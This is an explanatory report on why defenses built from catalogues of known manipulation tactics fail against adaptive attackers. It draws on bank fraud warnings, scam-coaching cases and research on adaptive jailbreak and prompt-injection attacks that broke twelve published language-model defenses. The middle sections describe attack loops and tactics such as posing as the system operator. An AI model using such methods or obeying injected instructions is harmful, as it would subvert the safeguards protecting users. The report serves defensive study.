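# Adaptive Manipulators and Defenses Built on Known Tactics

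## What are defenses built on known manipulation tactics?

Most advice on resisting manipulation relies on recognizing it. Somebody collects examples of what fraudsters, propagandists or high-pressure sellers have done, identifies the tactics, or recurring ways of influencing someone, such as false urgency or flattery, and teaches other people or a computer program to spot them. A known-tactic defense is any defense that works by recognizing tactics already observed and described. Fraud prevention has the best-documented examples, because fraud produces losses and complaints that investigators can count. The weakness of these defenses is that the attacker can read the advice too. This matters more if the attacker is an AI system that can try many approaches with little effort and keep whichever ones work.

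### A bank's warning list

The American Bankers Association, the trade group of US banks, publishes a typical list of red flags for fraud under the name #BanksNeverAskThat. The red flags for emails are an unusual sender address, misspelled words, scare tactics, suspicious links and unexpected attachments. The lists for texts, phone calls and payment apps add odd phone numbers, unexpected calls, requests for personal information and instructions to send money to yourself.

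Each item relies on an assumption about the manipulator. Looking for misspellings helps only if fraudsters write worse than banks do, which is no longer a safe assumption. According to Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025), chatbots have made clumsy grammar and weird phrasing useless as giveaways. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2026), delivered to a US Senate committee on bankers' behalf, makes the milder claim that such clues remain useful but are becoming less reliable.

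Checking the sender's address or the caller's number helps if the manipulator cannot fake the bank's. According to the bankers' own page, callers can fake their number. Scamwatch, Australia's official scam-reporting service, warns that a fraudulent text may appear in the same thread as the bank's real ones. Benda cited a survey of 14 large banks, two of which reported that 40 percent of calls showing a bank-owned number came from somebody else.

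Urgency is a good sign of manipulators who have to act quickly, such as a caller who claims that thieves are emptying the victim's account right now. But according to Benda, criminals running romance and investment frauds may spend weeks or months building trust before they mention money.

A short list of scam warning signs can mix cues about the thief's manner, such as urgency or poor spelling, with cues about the request, such as asking for a login code or a transfer "to yourself". A thief can easily change his manner, but the request depends on what banks do and what he needs from the victim, so he can drop it only by finding another route to the money.

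### Four forms, and how people make them

Red-flag lists are the most common form. The people who compile them usually start from complaints. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme (2025) found that bank impersonation made up 23 percent of its scam complaints over a few months, and responded with a list of things a bank should never ask. Lists are short, cheap and easy to distribute. More than 2,500 banks had joined one or both of the American Bankers Association's two fraud campaigns by October 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, banks relaunch fraud-fighting education campaigns* (2025).

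A second form of defense describes a typical scam from beginning to end. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, and its analysts use them to write FBI alerts about specific schemes. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lays out the steps of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans a reported $7.2 billion that year. A stranger makes contact by text, social media or a dating app and soon moves the conversation to a messaging platform. The target meets a group of supposed insiders, sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site, and sees fake profits there. Offers of loans encourage bigger deposits. When the target tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then vanish. Another scammer may then offer to recover the money. Someone who knows this sequence can recognize it partway through, even if no single message looks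 odd.

Complaints tend to include little about how the victim was thinking, so some researchers interview victims instead. For *The Psychology of Scams*, the British consumer organization Which? had an agency interview 20 people in 2022, five for each of four scam types, for 90 minutes each. Analysts looked for what the stories shared and identified two main ways scammers pushed people to pay: creating overwhelming urgency and coaching victims past their bank's warnings.

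Some researchers build a tactic taxonomy, a catalogue of named tactics. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) is a clear example. US law enforcement agencies had identified elderly fraud victims who were getting many calls from con artists. Officers took over the victims' phone lines, posed as them and recorded the pitches. The research team coded 128 full transcripts covering seven kinds of scam and marked 1,103 uses of an influence tactic, an average of 8.6 per transcript. It sorted these into thirteen categories. The most frequent was "phantom fixation" (dangling the prospect of riches), with 248 instances, followed by scarcity, with 168, and source credibility (claiming to represent a known business), with 121. The least frequent was playing a helpless dependent, with 15.

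The team then found most of the same tactics on home shopping television, including scarcity (a countdown clock), comparison (a crossed-out price), and social consensus (a happy caller). This is less surprising because the researchers defined an influence tactic as any method used to persuade. Persuasion covers every attempt to change beliefs or behavior, and manipulation is the part of it that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. The label "scarcity" fits a countdown to a real deadline, which informs viewers, as well as a countdown to a fake one, which exploits them. A person or program that flags every listed tactic will therefore also flag a good deal of ordinary selling.

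The same study gave a reason to teach tactics rather than finance. Victims of investment fraud answered 58 percent of eight financial questions correctly, against 41 percent for non-victims, which led the researchers to doubt that financial education alone would protect anyone. The foundation, renamed the FINRA Investor Education Foundation after its parent body became FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, soon turned the categories into a lesson. Its brochure for older investors, *Fighting Fraud 101* (2007), describes five tactics: phantom riches, source credibility, social consensus, reciprocity and scarcity. In the 2006 counts, those five make up about 59 percent of the coded instances. The brochure omits friendship and price comparison, though both were more frequent on the tapes than reciprocity or social consensus. The selection makes sense for a brochure about investments,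 where social consensus was among the most common tactics, but sorting the tapes into categories loses some detail, and turning the categories into a lesson loses more.

The remaining form is software. Usually, people label passages of text with techniques from a taxonomy, and a program is trained to reproduce their labels. It then labels new text by its resemblance to the training examples. Large language models can attempt the task without training on labelled examples. Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) tested this on synthetic examples in *Proactive Defense*, giving each model a list of persuasion techniques from a 2023 research competition and asking which ones a text contained. Models generally did well on appeals to authority and fear, but on red herrings (irrelevant distractions) and attacks on someone's reputation, several scored below 0.20 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes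 both misses and false alarms. Newer models have surpassed all those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what a detector could do today, though a better model given the same list would still look only for the techniques on it.

### What the record leaves out

All four forms inherit the gaps in their raw material, and two of those gaps are systematic.

First, the record contains only what human manipulators tried. The con artists on the 2006 tapes worked by telephone, one conversation at a time. Cryptocurrency investment fraud still depends heavily on people at keyboards, many of them trafficking victims forced to work by criminal groups in Southeast Asia. An approach that a human would find too slow, dull or expensive won't appear in the record, so its absence isn't evidence that it would fail.

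The FBI classed 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related, about 2 percent, with losses of $893 million. Benda thinks generative AI is "industrializing" traditional scams, not replacing them. That may well be right for now, but an unfamiliar method would be slow to appear in complaints, since victims have to recognize that something happened before they can report it.

The second gap is that the record contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The 2006 researchers surveyed 165 people after confirming that each had lost at least $1,000 to fraud. Only 20 to 60 percent admitted that they had been defrauded, depending on how the researchers asked. More recently, the FBI has been contacting people it believes are in the middle of a cryptocurrency fraud. It reached 3,780 in 2025, and 78 percent did not know that it was a scam, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto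 fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Many of them would presumably have found out later, when they tried to withdraw their money, so the figure overstates how many frauds are never detected.

Other victims know they have been deceived but don't report it. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion keep many victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, from coming forward. Benda adds that older victims worry their families will question their ability to manage money. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) compares the roughly $12 billion in annual losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, with an FTC estimate of $196 billion that allows for under-reporting. The larger figure is best read as an upper limit, because an FTC official in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses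 Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* puts the 2024 total at "as high as" $195.9 billion.

The missing cases probably don't resemble the reported ones, so the sample is likely biased as well as small. Victims usually report a fraud because they discover it, for example when a withdrawal never arrives. Influence that leaves its target content, or that changes a vote or a purchase without visible loss, leads to no such discovery. Better-hidden tactics are therefore less likely to reach the list. Undercover recordings avoid part of this problem because the police heard every pitch, including those a victim would not have seen through, but they were listening on the lines of people they already knew to be victims.

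### Attackers who adapt, and three kinds of novelty

An adaptive attacker takes the defense into account and changes approach according to what succeeds. For example, a scammer might learn what the bank's warning will say and prepare the customer for it. Tailoring a pitch to the victim is not quite enough. One con artist told the 2006 researchers that he opened each call to a devout woman with fifteen minutes of prayer, but he was adapting to her rather than to a defense.

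A static defense stays the same while somebody is attacking it. Whether a defense is static is separate from whether it relies on known tactics. For example, a red-flag list that its publisher revises every week relies on known tactics but is hardly static, while a fixed rule that large transfers wait 24 hours is static but doesn't involve recognizing tactics.

What the attacker changes matters as much as how often they change it. The mildest change is new wording for a known tactic. The brochure illustrates scarcity with a seller who has "only two units left". A fraudster can use the same tactic to sell concert tickets, or have a chatbot polish the wording. Rewording defeats checks for surface cues, such as misspellings or stock phrases, but a person who understands scarcity still has a fair chance of recognizing it.

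An attacker can also combine or order known tactics in a new way. In July 2026 the FBI described a scheme that begins when a fraud victim tells the scammers that they will report the crime to the FBI. Criminals then pose as FBI staff. According to Benda's summary of the alert, they use fake profiles, AI-generated videos of senior officials and a counterfeit complaint site. Little of this is new, since authority is one of the thirteen tactics of 2006 and recovery scams were among the seven types on the tapes. The order is new, because the second fraud starts from the victim's decision to report the first, as victims are advised to do.

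The third possibility is a tactic that nobody has described. Nobody can give a current example, but gaps in past lists suggest what one would be like. The 2006 team suspected that some con artists used an "expert snare", praising the victim's knowledge so that the victim would be embarrassed to ask basic questions. The team had named this tactic in earlier work, yet it is not among the thirteen. Someone trained only on the thirteen would have had no label for it, unless they stretched "friendship" to cover it. Deciding what counts as new is difficult because broad categories such as fear or friendship fit almost any new tactic. But the broader the categories are, the more honest messages they match.

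How much this matters is disputed. An attacker can change nearly everything that a list of known tactics describes, and the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by a committee of officials, academics and companies, acknowledges that warnings about particular scams may lag behind new ones and may not carry over to others. But the human weaknesses that scams exploit may be few and stable. Benda's account of AI-assisted fraud in 2026 features fear, urgency and trust in authority, much as telephone pitches did twenty years earlier, and the FTC committee thought that lessons about general tactics might stay useful as scams evolve. Defenders also adapt by reading new complaints every day, issuing alerts and relaunching campaigns. The committee found some support for both specific and general warnings, but no study that had compared the two.

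## Why does a fixed defense lose to an attacker who keeps trying?

Security engineers expect a fixed defense to fail eventually if attackers can study it and keep testing it. This reasoning comes from cryptography and computer security, and almost all the experiments behind it use machines as targets. Whether it applies to people depends on a few conditions that software meets more easily than a wary bank customer does.

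### Assume the attacker knows the defense

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that included a rule cryptographers still follow. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer of a cipher should assume that the enemy knows the method, so that security depends entirely on the key. Petitcolas, who has put the original article online, points out that the designer only has to treat the method as public, not publish it. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing a whole system takes much longer, and nobody can be sure who has already seen the system.

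A red-flag list relies entirely on a method that its publisher gives to everyone, including attackers, and it has no secret key to protect people once the method is known. A bank can keep its automatic fraud filters secret, but an attacker can still learn a lot about a filter by sending it messages and seeing which get through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of probing as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes some attempts, scores the results, selects the most promising, and updates its approach before proposing more. Someone trying to get phishing emails past a company's filter might write ten versions, see that two got through, and write ten more like those two. They don't need to understand why those two worked. Because a static defense responds the same way in every round, what they learned in earlier rounds still applies.

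### What blind repetition achieves

An attacker gains from repetition even without learning anything. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1 percent, ten attempts give a 10 percent chance of success, 100 give 63 percent, and 300 give 95 percent. A defense that cuts p to 0.1 percent only raises the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance from about 300 to about 3,000. A person typing each message by hand might give up before then, but a program can keep sending them.

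Most of the data on this comes from language models, because researchers can attack them thousands of times without hurting anyone. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a way around the refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated harmful requests without using a jailbreak. They tested 50 requests on Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old model, which complied with none of them on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times with identical wording, a second model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. That share may be too high, because the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

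The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true in practice, partly because targets differ. Suppose half of all targets give in to 2 percent of attempts and the other half never give in. A single attempt at a random target still succeeds 1 percent of the time. After 300 attempts at each target, the formula gives a success rate of 95 percent, but the attacker has succeeded with only about half of them and will gain almost nothing from more attempts.

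Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data from jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all requests improved much more slowly, because a few very resistant requests account for more and more of the remaining failures. For most models, the negative logarithm of this average fell roughly as the power law a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such resistant group. Every request eventually got through, and its average rose faster than the power law.

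The same slowdown appears with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI system reads for a user. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7 percent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent. The simple formula therefore overstates how often repeated attempts succeed against a mixed group of targets, though repetition is still a good way to find the vulnerable ones.

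### Why learning from failure works better

An attacker who learns from each failed attempt has better odds on the next. Suppose a message succeeds only if its opening, pretext and request are all correct, and the attacker has ten options for each. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so ten guesses have about a 1 percent chance. But if each response reveals which of the three parts worked, the attacker can test a new option for every part at once, and ten tries are always enough to find the right combination.

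Real defenses can't be broken one part at a time so neatly, but the example shows how much depends on the quality of the feedback. If the attacker learns only that the whole message failed, it has to guess among a thousand combinations. Nasr and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built an automated attacker. With only a yes-or-no result, its search would have been random, so they showed it the target's actual output and had another model grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

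The best measurement of how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts comes from a benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI model does an office job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to customers, while an attacking model controls some of the text it reads. The attacker tries to make the defender break a specific rule, for instance by approving an expense it should question. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh every round.

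In the first round, attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9 percent of contests against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini. (These figures from the full text revise the range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent in the earlier conference abstract by Jain and colleagues.) The defenders survived most contests, but the attackers' overall success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, when the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

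Those figures alone can't distinguish learning from repetition, since 15 blind attempts would also succeed more often than one. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios, in which all attackers had 15 tries but only some could see their previous attempts. The attackers with this memory won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for the others. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired, but the gap is still large without them. With so few contests, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but there is little doubt that memory helped.

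### Twelve published defenses

The most thorough test of fixed defenses is by Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tried to break 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that took each defense's design into account. The reported attack success rates for most of these defenses had been near zero.

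The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues replaced these with four kinds of search, and chose whichever seemed likely to work best on each defense:

- Gradient-based search uses access to the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording will help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well.
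- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model produce variations on them.
- Human search took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The automated attacks did well against all four types of defense.

| Type of defense | Defenses tested | How they work | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add instructions or markers that keep the model on its task | Above 95% for all three |
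| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate program to detect attacks | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for the others |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

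Kerckhoffs's assumption is that the attacker knows how the defense works, and tests of MELON measured how much that knowledge helps. MELON runs the AI system a second time with a different, hidden task and looks for actions that appear in both runs, which suggest that somebody has planted an instruction. An attacker that knew nothing about this succeeded 76 percent of the time. When given the published description and the code, it quickly found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95 percent, so secrecy had helped the defense a little.

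The human contestants beat every challenge. They could watch the AI system's reasoning and actions as it worked, and they learned immediately whether each attempt had succeeded, but nobody told them which defense they faced, or whether there was one. Most of their attempts failed. Against MELON, only 0 to 2.4 percent of attempts succeeded across six models, similar to the 1 percent in the calculation above, but the contestants still produced 69 successful attacks.

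At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. But this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

When the attacking program succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and the defense. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one of the seven defenses the researchers tested on it. PIGuard raised the median the most, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74 to 39 percent. Many successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many real ones.

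Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among the attacks that the evolutionary search tried. The search used foreign languages, encodings, unusual formats and official-looking disguises, all of which researchers had already described. Some attacks only reworded these tactics, and most of the others recombined them. A defender could have known every tactic on that list and still lost, so whether a machine can invent new tactics is less urgent than it might seem.

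The researchers were looking for any way to break each defense and had generous computing resources, so these success rates describe a determined attacker rather than an ordinary one. The target model also mattered. Against GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded 75 percent of the time with no defense and 47 percent with Spotlighting, which is poor protection but well short of total failure. The researchers also left out systems that settle their plan before reading any untrusted text, since most of the attacks could not have worked on them. But a second team reached the same main finding. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses and got past each of them more than half the time.

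### Training on past attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest machine equivalent to teaching people with a catalogue of old scams. They train models to resist large numbers of generated attacks, some made with simple rules and others found by automated search, in the hope that enough variety will teach the models to resist attacks in general.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker beat Circuit Breakers 100 percent of the time and StruQ in every case they tried. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a standard test, and their evolutionary search raised it to 96 percent. In most of its attempts on these defenses, the reinforcement-learning attacker posed as the system's own operator. This is a false claim of authority, one of the oldest entries in a tactic taxonomy.

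MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers tested both models. A standard, unchanging attack succeeded 35 percent of the time on the original model and 5 percent on the retrained one. The adaptive search succeeded 100 percent of the time on the original and 96 percent on the retrained one, and the median number of attempts it needed rose from 14 to 37. The training stopped most attacks that resembled its examples, as its developers had measured, but it mainly slowed an attacker who kept searching.

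A fixed defense loses partly because nobody can specify the full range of attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast language models with earlier work on image recognition, where researchers usually allowed the attacker to change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8 steps out of 255. A defender could search within that limit for the worst case and train on it. With language, any text might be an attack, so the training examples are a sample from an unlimited set. The sample is also biased toward attacks that somebody has already thought of, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to try others.

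Even with images, training on a fixed set of attacks failed. Nasr and colleagues note that training brought real robustness only when it generated fresh attacks against the model throughout, and then only against the types of attack it generated. Developers could also retrain a model whenever a new attack appears, but then the defense is no longer fixed.

People may well generalize better than these models did, because someone who has learned how false scarcity works has an explanation as well as examples. The experiments on models can't show how much that explanation helps. They do show that a good score on familiar attacks is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones, which matters for any training program that tests students on the kinds of scam it has just taught them.

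### Where fixed defenses have held

Some simple measures have withstood adaptive attacks, at least for a while. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to their defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. In two scenarios where the attacker typically invented some authority, its successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none, even though it had 15 rounds to find another tactic. In a third scenario, where the attacker tried to extract a password, it won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. A fixed warning about one known tactic can evidently work very well against that tactic, but an attacker that can choose its goal would presumably go after the password.

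Newer models are also much harder to attack. Security expert Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2 percent of single attempts and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. Schneier believes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) likewise reports that Sol resisted some kinds of attack better than others. OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded with about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, but attacks hidden in outside content worked 3.77 percent of the time on average.

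Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. According to VentureBeat, one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first try and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1 percent.

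*26th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes the most striking success for a defender, an informal challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant, also running on Opus 4.6, to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, 6,000 failures would mean that the success rate was very probably below 1 in 2,000. But each person made only three attempts on average, far fewer than the automated search usually needed in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Willison was impressed but advised against relying on such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

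### What changes when the target is a person

The attack loop works best when the attacker gets informative feedback, can make repeated attempts with little effort, and faces a target that stays the same. Language models in a laboratory meet all three conditions, but people meet them only partly.

The automated attackers that worked best on language models needed no inside access. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out, such an attacker only has to send messages and read the replies, and a scammer in a chat can do the same. How much the scammer learns varies a lot from target to target. A target who asks "why can't I call the bank myself?" tells the scammer which doubt to deal with next time, while someone who deletes a text without answering gives away very little.

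Hiding from attackers whether an attack worked may help to protect machines too. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that gives an ordinary-looking answer to successful and failed attacks alike, so the attacker has to work out whether the attack worked. Adaptive attacks weakened the system's defenses only modestly. But it had other protections as well, so this result can't be credited to hiding the outcome alone.

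A scammer may also have to wait a long time to learn whether a script works. In a romance fraud, weeks may pass before the target pays or refuses. The scammer can look at earlier signs instead, such as whether people reply, but a script that gets many replies may still bring in little money. Nasr and colleagues' attackers had a similar problem, since some of them found ways to raise their scores without breaking the defense.

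Making many attempts is easier than it used to be, because a chatbot can hold many conversations at once. But learning from people takes more attempts than learning from a machine. Suppose one script works on 1 percent of people and another on 2 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a scammer would have to try each on about 2,300 people to be reasonably sure which was better. A scammer can act on a hunch with much less data, and a large fraud operation might well reach that many people anyway. Still, dozens of attempts were enough to break most of the defenses on language models. An attacker could save time by practicing on simulated people, if they behave enough like real ones. Anthropic uses such simulations to test whether its models could run influence campaigns.

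People differ most from the models on the third condition, an unchanging target. The defenders in Jain and colleagues' main experiment had no memory of earlier attempts. A person who has just refused to read out a login code will probably be suspicious of the next caller who asks for it, and can hang up, block the number or ask a relative.

To test whether memory helps, Jain and colleagues let some defenders keep the whole conversation. Attackers using the same approach as before won 31.5 percent of contests against these defenders, down from 57.4 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from one of the three scenarios, where attackers' wins fell from 13 in 18 contests to 1. Memory seems to help when earlier attempts make the next one look suspicious, and an attacker can avoid that by changing the story completely.

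A scammer can also move on to somebody else. Like the forgetful defender, each new person knows nothing of the previous attempts, while the scammer remembers all of them. If 1 percent of people fall for a script, a scammer who contacts 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one victim, but each person's own risk is still 1 percent. That risk rises only if the scammer learns something from the first 299 people that also works on the next.

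It is unclear how often a tactic that worked on one person also works on another, and the evidence from models is mixed. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the model that had originally fallen for them, 67.2 percent worked again, but only 11.8 percent worked on the other two models. The second figure is an average, and the rate varied widely between pairs of models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 usually beat Gemini as well, but attacks that had beaten Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. People presumably vary too, so what an attacker learns from one victim may not help with the next.

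People who have learned from the same source share some of their defenses. American banks give their customers much the same warnings, so a customer in Ohio who has read them will look out for the same things as one in Texas. A scammer who finds a story that matches none of those warnings doesn't need to know much else about either customer.

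## How do scammers get past the warnings people are given?

Scammers can see how a bank warns its customers by opening an account there and trying to send money, so they can study the defense much as attackers in laboratory experiments do. They adapt mainly by avoiding the sign that people have learned to look for, explaining it away before the victim sees it, or imitating the defense itself.

### How scam-coaching works

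A customer who tries to move a large sum may have to get past an automatic system that flags unusual payments and an employee who asks questions. In scam-coaching, the scammer prepares the victim for both. *Would I lie to you?*, a warning that the Australian bank ANZ issued in August 2026, describes how scammers do this with fake investments, often in cryptocurrency.

The scammer spends days or weeks gaining the victim's trust. He then encourages secrecy and turns the victim against the bank, for instance by claiming that it doesn't want customers to make money with crypto. This gives the victim a reason to discount any warning from the bank, because a self-interested bank would say the same thing.

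The scammer also predicts the bank's questions and supplies the answers. Staff are likely to ask whether anybody else is involved, so he tells the victim to say that nobody is helping, that they have done their own research and that they know what they're doing. When ANZ's detection system flags a payment, some customers repeat these lines to get it released. Some walk into a branch wearing headphones, or with a phone in a pocket, and receive instructions while they talk to staff. A scammer who can hear that conversation learns what the bank asks, which should help him prepare the next victim.

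ANZ has responded with a new warning that anyone who tells you what to say to your bank is probably a scammer. A scammer can't easily avoid coaching the customer if an honest answer would stop the payment, but he can explain the coaching away. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banking trade body UK Finance, describes criminals who pose as police officers and recruit the customer for a supposed undercover investigation of a bank branch. The customer then believes that deceiving the staff is part of helping the police.

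ANZ describes coaching as a rising trend but gives no figures. Which? had already found it in its 2022 interviews with victims. The FTC committee that reviewed research on scam warnings cites a 2023 study of people who had paid scammers with gift cards. These people had seen the warning signs in the shops, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs.

### Three ways around a warning

The interviews by Which? include examples of all three adaptations. Bella (the names are not real) lost £7,750 in an investment scam. Her scammer told her not to mention "coin or crypto" in the payment description, saying that some countries restrict the trade. This is avoidance, because it removes a word that might have alerted the bank. Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, lost £1,000 to a man claiming to be from her bank, who had her pay in instalments. The instalments got around her transfer limit, and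 he told her they would stop a hacker from noticing the withdrawals.

Scammers can gain a victim's trust by predicting a warning and explaining it away. Ruth lost £9,000 in a payment she made while on the phone with a man who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. He described each screen before it appeared, including the fraud warning, which he said they needed to "override". Every correct prediction made him more believable. Aliyah's caller told her that a warning would appear and that he would remove it for the next instalment. Her bank didn't repeat the warning because she had already paid the same person, but it looked to Aliyah as if the caller controlled her account.

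Other victims seem to have read warnings in a similar way. *Digital payment transactions*, from heise online, reports a survey by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations, in which many people took warning messages as confirmation that they were doing the right thing.

Some scammers go further and disguise the scam itself as a security measure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) describes one version in *Cybercriminals Trick Victims into Transferring Funds to "Reverse" Instant Payments*. A text that appears to come from the victim's bank asks whether they have just tried to send $5,000. A careless customer who ignores the text is safe, but one who replies "no" gets a call from a number that matches the bank's. The caller offers to reverse the payment. He has the victim remove their email address from their payment app, then attaches the address to an account he controls.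 When the victim sends the money "to themselves", it goes to him.

Scammers can also exploit the checks that people make. Aliyah's caller invited her to look up his number on the bank's website, and it matched because he had faked it. When Ruth asked her caller how she could know that he wasn't a fraudster, he praised the question and listed some of her recent purchases. Both women were doing roughly what fraud campaigns recommend, but they let the scammer choose the evidence. Calling the bank back on a number they had found themselves would not have relied on evidence he chose.

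The three adaptations often appear together. AARP's *Fraud Wars Episode*, from the American organization for older people, describes the case of Marcia Hubelbank, a 73-year-old teacher in Boston. A text about unusual activity on her Apple Pay account led her to a man who claimed to work in her bank's fraud division and told her she would have to "lie a little to the bank" about why she was withdrawing so much cash. A concerned teller handed her a leaflet about fraud and asked whether she was acting willingly. Hubelbank said she was fine, because she believed her bank had asked her to lie. She fed the cash into a Bitcoin machine, and within days she had lost $50,000.

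In the United States, the number of people aged 60 or over who reported losing at least $10,000 to someone posing as a business or government agency rose from 1,790 in 2020 to 8,269 in 2024, according to the FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025). Combined losses among those who lost more than $100,000 rose from $55 million to $445 million over the same period, the FTC announced. These totals cover all business and government impersonation, so they don't show how much of the growth comes from fake alerts. Some of the scammers pose as the FTC itself, occasionally using the names of real staff.

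### The people nobody interviews

Which? recruited only people who had lost at least £500, so any warning in their stories had failed. Suppose 1,000 people see a warning during a scam and 800 stop. Researchers who interview only people who lost money will choose from the other 200 and hear only about failed warnings. People saved by a warning may not know it, if they closed the app with a vague feeling of doubt and never heard from the scammer again.

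The German survey has a similar problem. Only 16 percent of those who had fallen for a scam recognized it after receiving a warning, but that group presumably excludes people who backed out in time.

Victims' accounts can therefore show how a scammer got past a warning but not how often this happens. They also can't show that coaching made the difference, because nobody compared these victims with people who heard the same pitch and refused. A cashier asked Susan, another of the 20 victims interviewed, whether she was sure the request was genuine. She needed no coaching to be sure, because she thought it came from her daughter. Which? was also campaigning for banks to refund victims, and it used the interviews to argue that victims could hardly have protected themselves. That may be true of these 20 people but not of everyone the scammers contacted.

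### When warnings fail and what improves them

Experiments avoid this problem by counting everyone who sees a warning, including those who stop. For *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023), Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca gave British adults three payment requests in a simulated banking app: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and overdue tax. One of the three requests was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned rewards for paying the honest requests and avoiding the fraudulent one, and 8,958 people responded to all three.

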